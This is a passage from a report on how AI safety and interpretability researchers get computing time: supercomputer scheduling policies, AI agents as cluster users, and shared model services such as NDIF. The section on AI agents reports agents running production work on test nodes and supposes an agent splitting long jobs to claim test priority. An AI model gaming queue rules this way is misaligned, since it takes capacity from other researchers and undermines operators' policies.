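CSCS engineers gave Apertus close attention and rewrote part of the model's code to run about 20% faster. CSCS could not do this for every project. Conciatore and colleagues say a central team can't keep up with all the software that AI researchers want, which is one reason for letting researchers run their own services. But CSCS can test only a few widely used containers after each system update, so researchers with unusual software are more likely to discover problems themselves.

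Security also limits what researchers can do. During the Apertus project, someone ran a web crawler from Alps to check which sites had opted out of AI training. The traffic looked like an attack, and internet providers raised the alarm. If they had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to outside services. CSCS bans web crawling on Alps and monitors outgoing traffic. In August 2026 it limited how much computing each user can do on the login nodes and warned that this might affect code editors and AI agents.

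When these demands conflict, Schuppli and colleagues would set priorities by CSCS's mission, which they define as science that needs large-scale computing. They also want to support smaller experiments, but a half-hour test on two nodes has lower priority for staff time than training the next Apertus model.

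## Scheduling for immediate access: MIT Lincoln Laboratory and later experiments

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Massachusetts, runs supercomputers on which jobs normally start as soon as a researcher submits them. It does this by limiting how much of the machine each person can use at once. Other centres have tried reservations, priority queues, interrupting other people's jobs and running several jobs on the same node. All of these methods have drawbacks, which usually affect someone other than the researcher whose job starts sooner.

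### Limits instead of queues

The laboratory began the project in 2003 for engineers who developed algorithms on desktop computers and wanted more power without learning to use a batch system. *Lessons Learned from a Decade of Providing Interactive, On-Demand High Performance Computing* (Mullen, Reuther and colleagues, 2019) explains that the system used ordinary hardware with unusual scheduler settings. Each user could run jobs on up to about an eighth of the cores and could email the administrators for a temporary increase. This limit usually left some cores free, so new jobs could start at once.

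Eight users at their limit would fill such a machine, so a ninth would have to wait. The system works because people stop using cores while they read results or edit code. Mullen and colleagues have in mind jobs lasting five minutes to three hours, which would include most of the interpretability experiments described earlier.

Even with free cores, a very large job can be slow to start. In 2018 the laboratory had just added 648 nodes with 41,472 cores, and its first attempts to start the numerical software MATLAB across 40,000 of them took 30 to 60 minutes. *Interactive Supercomputing on 40,000 Cores for Machine Learning and Data Analysis* (Reuther, Kepner and colleagues, 2018) describes the fix. The team had Slurm start a single launcher program on each node, which then started everything else there. They also copied the software onto every node's own disk, so that thousands of programs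 didn't all load it from shared storage at once. After these changes, the machine learning package TensorFlow started across 32,000 cores in about four seconds, and 262,000 copies of Octave, a program similar to MATLAB, started in 40 seconds.

These times measure how fast jobs start when nodes are free, but they don't measure how often users find free nodes. They also come from a machine without GPUs. An interpretability experiment on eight GPUs involves only a few programs, so the researcher would gain much more from the per-user limits than from the faster launcher.

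Most centres judge themselves by utilisation, the share of the machine in use. Mullen and colleagues argue that this conflicts with interactive work, because keeping a machine full requires a backlog of waiting jobs. They prefer to divide the time users save by the full cost of the system, including training and administration, and report a return of two to ten times the cost, or more. But they compare parallel jobs with the same work run as a single process, so the result supports having a supercomputer without showing that immediate access is worth more than queued access.

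### What free nodes cost

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 20 researchers each work like the one in the earlier example, running a half-hour experiment on two four-GPU nodes and then reading the result for half an hour. At any moment, each has an even chance of needing nodes. On average they need 20 nodes between them, but sometimes they need many more. If they work independently, and ignoring the effect of delays on later demand, the centre faces these choices:

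| Nodes set aside | Chance that demand exceeds them | Average share idle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 9% |
| 24 | 13% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |

Setting aside 40 nodes is equivalent to letting each of 20 researchers hold two nodes all day, and it leaves 20 nodes idle. A shared pool of 30 is almost as responsive and leaves ten idle, or 2.5% of a 400-node machine. The pool works less well if the researchers all have the same conference deadline, because their demands then rise together.

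*Interactive and Urgent HPC*, a March 2026 review, reports a common view among practitioners that reserving less than 10% of nodes is enough for most interactive users. The rule is plausible, since the pool in the example is 7.5% of the machine, but it comes from discussions among practitioners, who disagree about whether 10% is enough. The reviewers drew their material from workshops they had organised and from their own expertise, and the lead author works at Lincoln Laboratory. They note that supercomputing has few standard tests of how quickly a system responds, since most benchmarks measure how much work it completes.

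A centre can waste less capacity by filling the idle nodes with jobs that it can stop at short notice. Lincoln Laboratory calls these "spot jobs" and lets users run them beyond their normal limits. Byun, Kepner and colleagues first tried Slurm's built-in preemption, but it was far too slow (*Best of Both Worlds*, 2020). A 4,096-core job that took half a second to schedule on idle nodes took several hundred times as long when Slurm had to clear spot jobs from the nodes first.

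Slurm could stop jobs and start jobs quickly if it did the two separately, so the team separated them. The laboratory keeps enough nodes free for one user's full limit, and interactive jobs start on those nodes. Once a minute, a script checks whether enough nodes are still free and, if not, stops spot jobs until enough are. It stops the newest jobs first, so that older ones are more likely to finish, and returns the stopped jobs to the queue. In tests, interactive jobs mostly started as fast as on an idle machine, but the team submitted them more than a minute apart. If two large jobs arrive within the same minute, the second may have to wait for the script.

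In the example, the 20 researchers submit about 20 experiments an hour. They would rarely submit more than two in the same minute, so four free nodes would usually be enough, instead of the ten that are idle in the 30-node pool.

But stopping jobs also wastes computing. The researchers run 200 experiments in a ten-hour day, and at worst each one interrupts batch work on two nodes. If the batch jobs save their work every hour, each interruption loses half an hour per node on average, or 200 node-hours over the day. The 30-node pool wastes only 100. If the jobs save every ten minutes, the loss from preemption falls to about 33 node-hours. Stopping the newest jobs first should reduce it further, since they have done less work. Preemption is therefore worthwhile only if the batch jobs save their work often or have just started.

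### Reservations and special queues

Reservations suit planned sessions, but researchers often don't know a day ahead when they will have something to test. Under its *Resource Usage Policies*, NERSC also charges the user for the whole reservation, as OLCF does, including gaps between jobs and time spent restarting nodes.

Debug queues are easier to use, but their sessions are short and, according to *Interactive and Urgent HPC*, they usually have few nodes. NERSC's debug queue also bans chaining, in which one batch job submits the next. NERSC's separate interactive queue is a better choice for interpretability research because it allows analysis as well as testing. Researchers who need only one or two GPUs can use a version of that queue in which jobs share nodes.

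Jobs in NERSC's "realtime" queue get very high priority at the normal charge rate. Access requires a special request and is limited to jobs connected to something outside the computer that needs processing on demand, such as a running experiment. A job would probably not qualify just because a person is waiting to read its result.

Users in a hurry can instead submit jobs to the "premium" queue. According to NERSC, it charges a project's allocation at twice the normal rate, and at four times once the project has spent 20% of its allocation that way. An ordinary award would often cover this for a small interpretability project. However, NERSC intends the queue for scientific emergencies and aims to keep it to 10% of all use. If many people used it, their jobs would gain little advantage.

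Centres that use preemption differ in how well they protect interrupted jobs. NERSC guarantees preemptable jobs two hours before it can stop them, and then charges them a quarter of the normal GPU rate. The guarantee protects the jobs' owners, but a node may take up to two hours to become free. The University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* lets interactive jobs displace general ones after only a five-minute warning. The displaced job later restarts from the beginning of its script, so its owner loses any unsaved work.

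A researcher can also wait less under ordinary rules by requesting less time. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) models the queue on ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer. For a 16-node job submitted on a typical Tuesday morning, the predicted wait rose sharply once the requested time reached four hours, so the paper advised requesting two hours or less. Researchers can also choose between machines. Some jobs at TACC wait more than 24 hours, and *Toward Smart Scheduling in Tapis* (2024) proposes predicting the wait on each available machine and comparing it with the time needed to set up a new one for the job.

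### Taking turns on the same processors

A scheduler can use the idle time in interactive jobs by letting two or more jobs take turns on the same processors, as programs do on a laptop. In *Oversubscribing Scheduling*, Minami (2025) uses "oversubscribing" to mean this sharing of processors, not requests for more computing time than a centre has. Minami tested it with simulations based on records from production supercomputers and with a prototype on real hardware. Most jobs started within one second, and the system as a whole lost 2.7% to 5.2% of its performance.

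The records show that interactive jobs typically used the processors in about ten bursts, most of them shorter than 30 seconds, which helps explain why the loss was so small. Minami also compared this approach with a separate interactive queue. The best share of the machine to set aside for such a queue varied from 2% to 18% depending on the mix of jobs, so a fixed 10% would sometimes be too much and sometimes too little.

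Individual jobs can slow down much more. When 76% of the workload was interactive, the worst slowdown was a factor of 4.8. At that rate, a 30-minute experiment takes 144 minutes, which is longer than waiting 90 minutes in a queue and then running at full speed. Parallel jobs can lose more than half their performance, because one delayed process holds up all the others. Scheduling all of a job's processes to run at the same time reduces this loss.

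In November 2025, Minami, Endo and colleagues reported further hardware tests in *Physical System Study on Balancing Interactive and Batch Job Performance*, which again showed shorter waits with little effect on total output. The team also measured memory use, which may be the main obstacle to sharing processors when jobs run large language models. Jobs can take turns on a processor, but their data normally stays in memory. A large model fills that memory even when nobody is using it, which may leave no room for a second job. Lincoln Laboratory similarly decided against pausing spot jobs because it wanted interactive jobs to have all of a node's memory.

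### Sharing nodes at George Washington University

Jobs can also share a node without taking turns, if each gets its own processors, memory and GPUs. The George Washington University introduced this on Pegasus, a cluster of about 205 nodes, 42 of them with GPUs, used by 800 active researchers. Until then, every job had received whole nodes. MacLachlan, Creech and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems*, found that many jobs left most of a node idle. Some users had put CPU-only jobs on GPU nodes so that the jobs would start sooner. In one example, three such jobs occupied a GPU node over five days while barely using its GPUs.

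Under the new system, users state how many processors and GPUs and how much memory they need, and Slurm fits several jobs onto a node. For the first 90 days they could still submit jobs the old way, and small programs translated old requests into new ones where possible. Staff held meetings and showed users how little of their reserved hardware they were using.

| Jobs | Number | Median wait | Wait exceeded by 10% of jobs |
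|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, before the change | 61,077 | 81 minutes | 93 hours |
| GPU, new method | 14,796 | 3.4 minutes | 7.7 hours |
| GPU, old method during the transition | 6,484 | 344 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| CPU, before the change | 393,188 | 277 minutes | 50 hours |
| CPU, new method | 31,563 | 3 minutes | 13 hours |
| CPU, old method during the transition | 49,428 | 295 minutes | 11 hours |

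A fall from 81 minutes to 3.4 would let the researcher in the earlier example go from four rounds a day to nine. But this comparison, between jobs that used the new method and all earlier jobs, overstates the benefit to users as a whole. Users chose when to switch, and those with small, flexible jobs had the most to gain. Many who tried the new method went back to the old one within a few jobs, while those who saw shorter waits probably stayed.

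There was no control group, and MacLachlan and colleagues don't give the length of the period before the change, which may have included busier times of the year. The longest waits also fell sharply for jobs submitted the old way, which could mean that sharing had freed nodes for everyone or that demand was lower.

The published figures show only that the median wait for all GPU jobs during the transition was between 3.4 and 138 minutes. The earlier median was 81 minutes, so the typical GPU job may have waited less or more than before. Among CPU jobs, 61% still used the old method, and their median wait was slightly longer than before the change.

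Even so, the method probably helped. A job that needs one GPU can start on a partly occupied node instead of waiting for an empty one, and small jobs gain most from this. The study is good evidence that whole-node scheduling made small jobs wait unnecessarily, though it doesn't reliably show how large the improvement was.

An oversubscribed national machine would probably gain less. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) found that 80% to 90% of the nodes on NSF machines were in use, which is typical where the scheduler holds nodes idle for large parallel jobs. Jobs that fill whole nodes leave no spare GPUs to share, so the eight-GPU experiment, which fills two four-GPU nodes, wouldn't benefit directly. Some machines already allow sharing, including Perlmutter for jobs that need one or two GPUs.

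High demand can also keep queues long. If sharing frees 10% of a machine for which researchers have requested twice the available time, other jobs will soon fill the space, so more experiments will run but the queue may be almost as long. A national centre that still gives whole nodes to one-GPU jobs should adopt sharing, but it shouldn't expect waits to fall to three minutes.

### AI agents as users

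Researchers increasingly ask AI agents to write code, submit jobs and revise them. Some of the resulting behaviour predates agents. In *Optimizing Resource Management for Machine Learning Workloads in High-Performance Clusters*, Zhang and Dai compared records from four clusters and found that deep learning jobs tended to be shorter than traditional ones. Users also cancelled many of the deep learning jobs because they saw early results and decided to try something else.

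In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported how agents were using a Harvard University cluster with about 2,000 GPUs. They recorded activity from 7 July to 1 August 2026 and identified agents by tracing which programs had started each process on the login nodes. People using agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours.

| | Agents | People |
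|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to submit a revised job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |

Batch systems are designed for users who submit a modest number of carefully prepared jobs and come back later. Agents often submit a job to find out whether it works, then cancel it, edit the code and try again. They also repeatedly check with the scheduler whether a job has finished, up to 14 times as often per job as people do among the heaviest users. NERSC advises users who automate these checks to leave about five minutes between them, which is a long wait for an agent that reads a result in seconds.

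Queue rules also rely on users to describe their work honestly. A centre that gives short jobs priority assumes that most of them are tests. An agent could split a long computation into five-minute pieces, save its progress after each and get test priority for all of it. Zheng and colleagues raise this as a hypothetical, but they observed agents running production work on the test nodes. Agents sent 1.07% of their jobs to those nodes, compared with 0.29% for people.

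The differences may partly reflect who uses agents, since early adopters may already have been running more and shorter experiments. The time to submit a revised job also appears to include the queue wait and run time, so it doesn't measure how much faster agents analyse results. The gap between agents and people narrows for slower work, with 91% of agents' cycles and 89% of people's finishing within three hours.

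Zheng and colleagues suggest giving trial jobs fast service, with limits on their length and number, and withdrawing the privilege from users whose jobs don't behave like trials. The scheduler could notify an agent when a job finishes, so the agent doesn't have to check repeatedly. More detailed descriptions of a cluster's hardware could also keep agents from requesting a scarce new GPU for work that would run equally well on an old one. The team has not tested whether these proposals would shorten waits, or explained how a scheduler would identify a genuine trial.

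*Experimental Computing Laboratory (ExCL) Monthly Meeting* (Moulton, Young and Vetter, 2026) describes changes at a small test facility at Oak Ridge, where growing AI work had led users to compete for the same machines. In August 2026 staff were considering making the most popular GPU systems available only through interactive Slurm sessions. They had already limited each user to one processor core's worth of computing on the login server, and they planned a separate virtual machine for the coding agent Claude, whose background jobs can continue after the user closes the program.

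### Do agents make waiting more or less costly?

Agents shorten the analysis part of a round and can work through the night. Suppose an agent runs the same half-hour experiments as the researcher in the earlier example, needs almost no time to read the results and never stops. It completes 41 rounds a day with five-minute waits and 12 with 90-minute waits, compared with nine and four for the researcher. The longer wait reduces the agent's daily total by 29 rounds and the researcher's by five, although the delayed agent still completes more rounds than the researcher does with short waits.

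An agent can make up for experiments lost to long waits by working on several questions at once. Four lines of work, each with 90-minute waits, give 48 rounds a day. This suits hyperparameter sweeps and tests of unrelated ideas, but it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. A chain of 30 such experiments takes less than 18 hours with five-minute waits and two and a half days with 90-minute waits, however many other chains the agent is running. Long waits therefore slow broad searches less than they slow the step-by-step work common in interpretability research.

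Running several lines at once also affects other users. Twenty agents with four lines each could have 80 jobs running or waiting, compared with at most 20 for the 20 researchers in the pool example. Lincoln Laboratory's limits would keep any one user from taking over the machine, but they depend on users pausing between jobs. If eight people had agents running jobs up to their limits day and night, a ninth user might never find a free node.

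The size of an award also matters more for the agent. At 41 rounds a day, it would use 9,840 GPU-hours in 60 days, more than four times what the person needs. That is almost all of a British Gateway award, and the agent would use up an ACCESS Explore award on DeltaAI in less than three weeks.

However, agents weaken the main objection to letting researchers hold GPUs, which is that the GPUs sit idle between experiments. In a four-hour interactive session on Perlmutter, a person can run four half-hour experiments. An agent that already has a method for choosing the next experiment could run eight, with hardly any idle time.

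## Shared model services and compute set aside for AI safety research

When twenty researchers study the same language model on a supercomputer, each normally loads a separate copy onto separate GPUs, which sit idle while the researcher reads the results. A shared service instead keeps one copy loaded and lets everyone send small experiments to it. The service's operator holds the GPUs, so researchers don't need allocations of their own.

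Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to do this for interpretability research. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the Python library researchers use to access it. David Bau, a co-author, took part in the NSF's 2024 workshop.

They argue that interpretability research has fallen behind the models it is meant to explain. In a sample of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Hardware and engineering limits are plausible reasons for the gap, but some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, so the gap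 doesn't show how many would switch to larger ones if they could.

### From a few lines of code to a remote experiment

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, an experiment goes through six steps:

1. The researcher opens a model in NNsight on an ordinary computer. NNsight downloads an outline of the model's parts but not its parameters, so the computer doesn't need a GPU.
2. Inside a marked block of code, the researcher specifies which activations to read or overwrite, using the notation of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. NNsight records these operations in an "intervention graph" instead of running them immediately.
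3. If the researcher wishes, NNsight tries the operations on placeholder data of the right dimensions, which catches some mistakes before the request leaves the computer.
4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which places it in a queue for the chosen model.
5. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's prompts and carries out the recorded operations at the right points.
6. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

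One example uses two prompts, about the cities where the Colosseum and the Louvre are located. About three lines of code copy an activation from the Colosseum prompt into the same layer of the Louvre prompt, and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome.

An intervention can read values from the model, compute with them and write new values back. It can't use a late layer's activation to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the model has already computed the earlier layer by then. A researcher who needs to do this can group several runs into one "session", in which later runs use values from earlier ones. NDIF receives the session as a single request, so a procedure with several steps joins the queue only once.

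NDIF lets researchers share a model by running their requests one after another, and each person's changes apply only to that person's run. When the paper appeared, NDIF could not yet combine several users' requests in one run, but this was planned. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also gives remote access to a model's activations, but each user needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, which makes sharing unsafe.

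### Where the time savings come from

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the kind of overwriting used in the Louvre example on a batch of 32 prompts. They compared NDIF with a server with four H100 GPUs, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the server, the time to load a model grew almost in proportion to its size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so its set-up time was negligible. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each run, and NDIF was faster only for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

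They also tested Petals, in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at interventions. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back, whereas NDIF changes them where the model runs.

These tests leave out queue time, which is probably where a preloaded model saves the most. On the four-GPU server, NNsight loaded an 8-billion-parameter model in six seconds and ran the intervention in a third of a second. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would load in about a minute, so a researcher who already has a suitable server gains little from a preloaded model. But a researcher who has to queue for a server could save hours, given the five-hour average wait in the A100 production queue on Delta, which now hosts NDIF.

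If an experiment takes ten seconds and starts at once, reading the result takes up nearly the whole round. The researcher in the earlier example could then complete almost 20 rounds in a ten-hour day, compared with nine when each experiment takes half an hour and waits five minutes to start.

That speed depends on other users' requests being short too. Suppose 20 researchers share one copy of a model, and each spends 30 minutes reading a result before sending the next request:

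| Length of each request | Share of time the model is busy | Rounds per researcher per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11% | Almost 20 |
| 1 minute | About 60% | About 19 |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 1 |

With ten-second requests, eight GPUs could serve all 20 people. The pool of 30 four-GPU nodes in the previous section needed 120 GPUs for the same number of people, but it could handle half-hour experiments. If all 20 people sent half-hour requests to one shared copy of the model, each would get one result a day, no better than waiting overnight in a batch queue.

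Many of the interpretability experiments described earlier took between 20 minutes and three hours. Some of them probably consist of thousands of short runs, which a researcher could send as separate requests so that other users' requests can run in between. This would shorten those users' waits but wouldn't reduce the total amount of computation.

### NDIF in 2026

NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the NSF funded NDIF with a $9 million award to Northeastern, and names DeltaAI as the host machine. By April 2026, NDIF's *The Fabric* named Delta instead, with nodes containing H200 and A40 GPUs. A June 2026 copy of NDIF's front page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, a total of 32 GPUs for a service intended for the whole country.

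The same page marks the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. It marks the 405-billion-parameter version and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". The reason may be memory, because the H200 node has about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for either warm model but not both. The 405-billion-parameter Llama needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 at one byte. A researcher who wants a warm model may therefore have to wait for NDIF to load it, and perhaps for someone else to finish with the other one.

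NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. NDIF offers to load models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training.

Getting access to NDIF takes much less work than applying for an allocation. NDIF's *Get Started* tells researchers to install NNsight, register for a free key and start. It mentions no proposal, GPU-hour budget or end date. Researchers can develop a method with a small model on their own computer, then run the same code on a large one through NDIF. Those who prefer not to write code can use a web application called Workbench.

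NDIF's pages are less clear about who qualifies. *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use, while *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a documentation page for lmprobe, a separate tool that connects to NDIF, warned in 2026 that only users based in the United States had access. A researcher in Britain, France or Switzerland will probably need a US collaborator. NNsight itself runs on researchers' own hardware in any country.

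### Experiments that still need an allocation

Users can do limited training on NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show how to train a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model) and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations). But users can't permanently change the shared model, so retraining all of its parameters requires separate GPUs.

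A project can need an allocation for one part of its work and only a shared service for another. The fine-tuning in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* would have needed an allocation. The mechanistic analysis was small enough for a shared service such as NDIF, but it examined the newly fine-tuned models, so NDIF would have had to load them first.

Some work on unchanged models is also too heavy for a shared service. Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from a very large amount of text, and collecting them could occupy a shared model for hours.

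Researchers also depend on NDIF's choice of models. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, so anyone studying newer models has to find other hardware or ask NDIF to load them. Closed models such as Claude are unavailable because their developers don't release the parameters. These developers could run the same software on their own models without releasing the parameters, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage them to.

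NDIF doesn't appear to guarantee response times either. With 32 GPUs, it has little room to add copies of a model when demand surges before conference deadlines.

Other centres could run their own version because the NDIF software is open source. A group with an award on Isambard-AI could share one loaded model among its members, but the group would have to restart the service every day because of the 24-hour walltime limit. The self-managed sandboxes on Alps would avoid those restarts.

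### Argonne's service on a batch-scheduled machine

Argonne National Laboratory has built a model service on top of an ordinary batch scheduler. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes with eight A100 GPUs each. Researchers send prompts in the format OpenAI uses for its commercial models, so existing programs need few changes. A gateway checks the user's identity and passes the request to Sophia. If the model is already loaded, it responds at once. Otherwise, the service submits a job to the scheduler, waits for free nodes and loads the model.

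Argonne's service accepts prompts and returns text or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It runs only functions that administrators have approved, so researchers can't use it to overwrite activations. It suits alignment research on how models behave, such as comparing several models' answers to the same questions. In one comparison of 15 models, the service reportedly cut total evaluation time by 40% because researchers no longer had to set up each model by hand.

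Start-up time includes the queue wait and the time to load the model, which grows with model size. Tanikanti and colleagues give no measured figure for it. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, while one with 405 billion needs at least 800 gigabytes, which takes three of Sophia's standard nodes. Users can check whether a model is running, starting or still in the queue.

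Argonne keeps a model loaded until nobody has used it for two hours. A researcher who sends a request every half hour would keep it loaded all day, and might wait for the scheduler only in the morning. But each time people stop using a large model, a whole node can sit idle for up to two hours, or 16 GPU-hours.

At low demand, the gateway slows down each answer. With one request per second to a 70-billion-parameter model, the median response took 9.2 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for requests sent straight to the software running the model. When 1,000 requests arrived at once, the gateway managed the flow better, and the median was 46.9 seconds instead of 80.2. The service can also start more copies of a busy model, each on eight GPUs. In a separate test with 1,000 simultaneous requests, this helped considerably:

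| Copies of the model | Requests completed per second | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 54.5 seconds |
| 2 | 14.6 | 30.1 seconds |
| 3 | 20.9 | 18.8 seconds |
| 4 | 23.9 | 16.0 seconds |

The fourth copy added much less speed than the second, and Tanikanti and colleagues attribute this to the software that distributes requests among the copies. Even one copy is fast enough for most studies of model behaviour, because it would answer 1,000 prompts in about two minutes, far less time than a researcher needs to analyse the answers.

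For larger jobs, researchers can submit a file of prompts as a batch, which runs as a separate job with its own copy of the model. Batches generate text faster once they are running, but each must first wait for nodes and load the model. Argonne recommends them mainly for more than 10,000 requests.

The service responded quickly, but it was lightly used on average, so it is unclear whether it could serve enough users to replace allocations for a whole research community. In its first ten months, it had 76 users and handled 8.7 million requests. That is about one request every three seconds, or roughly 4% of what a single copy of the 70-billion-parameter model could handle in the tests. Demand came in bursts and was spread over many models, so the load was sometimes much higher.

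### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

Another way to give safety researchers faster access is to reserve a conventional cluster for them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, set up a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for research on machine learning safety. According to CAIS's *compute cluster*, access is free and a dedicated team supports users. Unlike users of a shared model service, people with their own GPUs can train models, install their own software and choose any open-weight model.

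By April 2025, however, CAIS had stopped accepting applications. According to the application form, anyone could apply in principle, but the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. It isn't clear whether CAIS has since reopened applications, so a new research group can't count on getting access.

Reserving a cluster for one subject has some advantages even if the cluster is small. Applicants don't have to present a safety study as a contribution to physics or medicine, and reviewers are more likely to understand why the experiments can't all be planned in advance. The NAIRR pilot offers part of this benefit by naming interpretability as a priority, but its users still share machines with researchers in other fields.

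Short queue waits depend much more on how many people the operator admits. The CAIS cluster has 256 GPUs, enough for 32 people to use eight each at the same time. If every user needed eight GPUs half the time, like the researcher in the earlier example, demand would exceed supply about 2% of the time with 50 users and about 95% of the time with 80, under the same rules. A single training run on all 256 GPUs would make everyone else wait, however few users there were.

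A small cluster can keep waits short by closing applications when it is full, but researchers without access then have to look elsewhere. National centres can't easily do the same, because they have to serve many fields and justify whom they exclude. They could reserve some nodes for interpretability or alignment research, but waits for those nodes would stay short only if the centres also limited how many people used them or how long each experiment could run.
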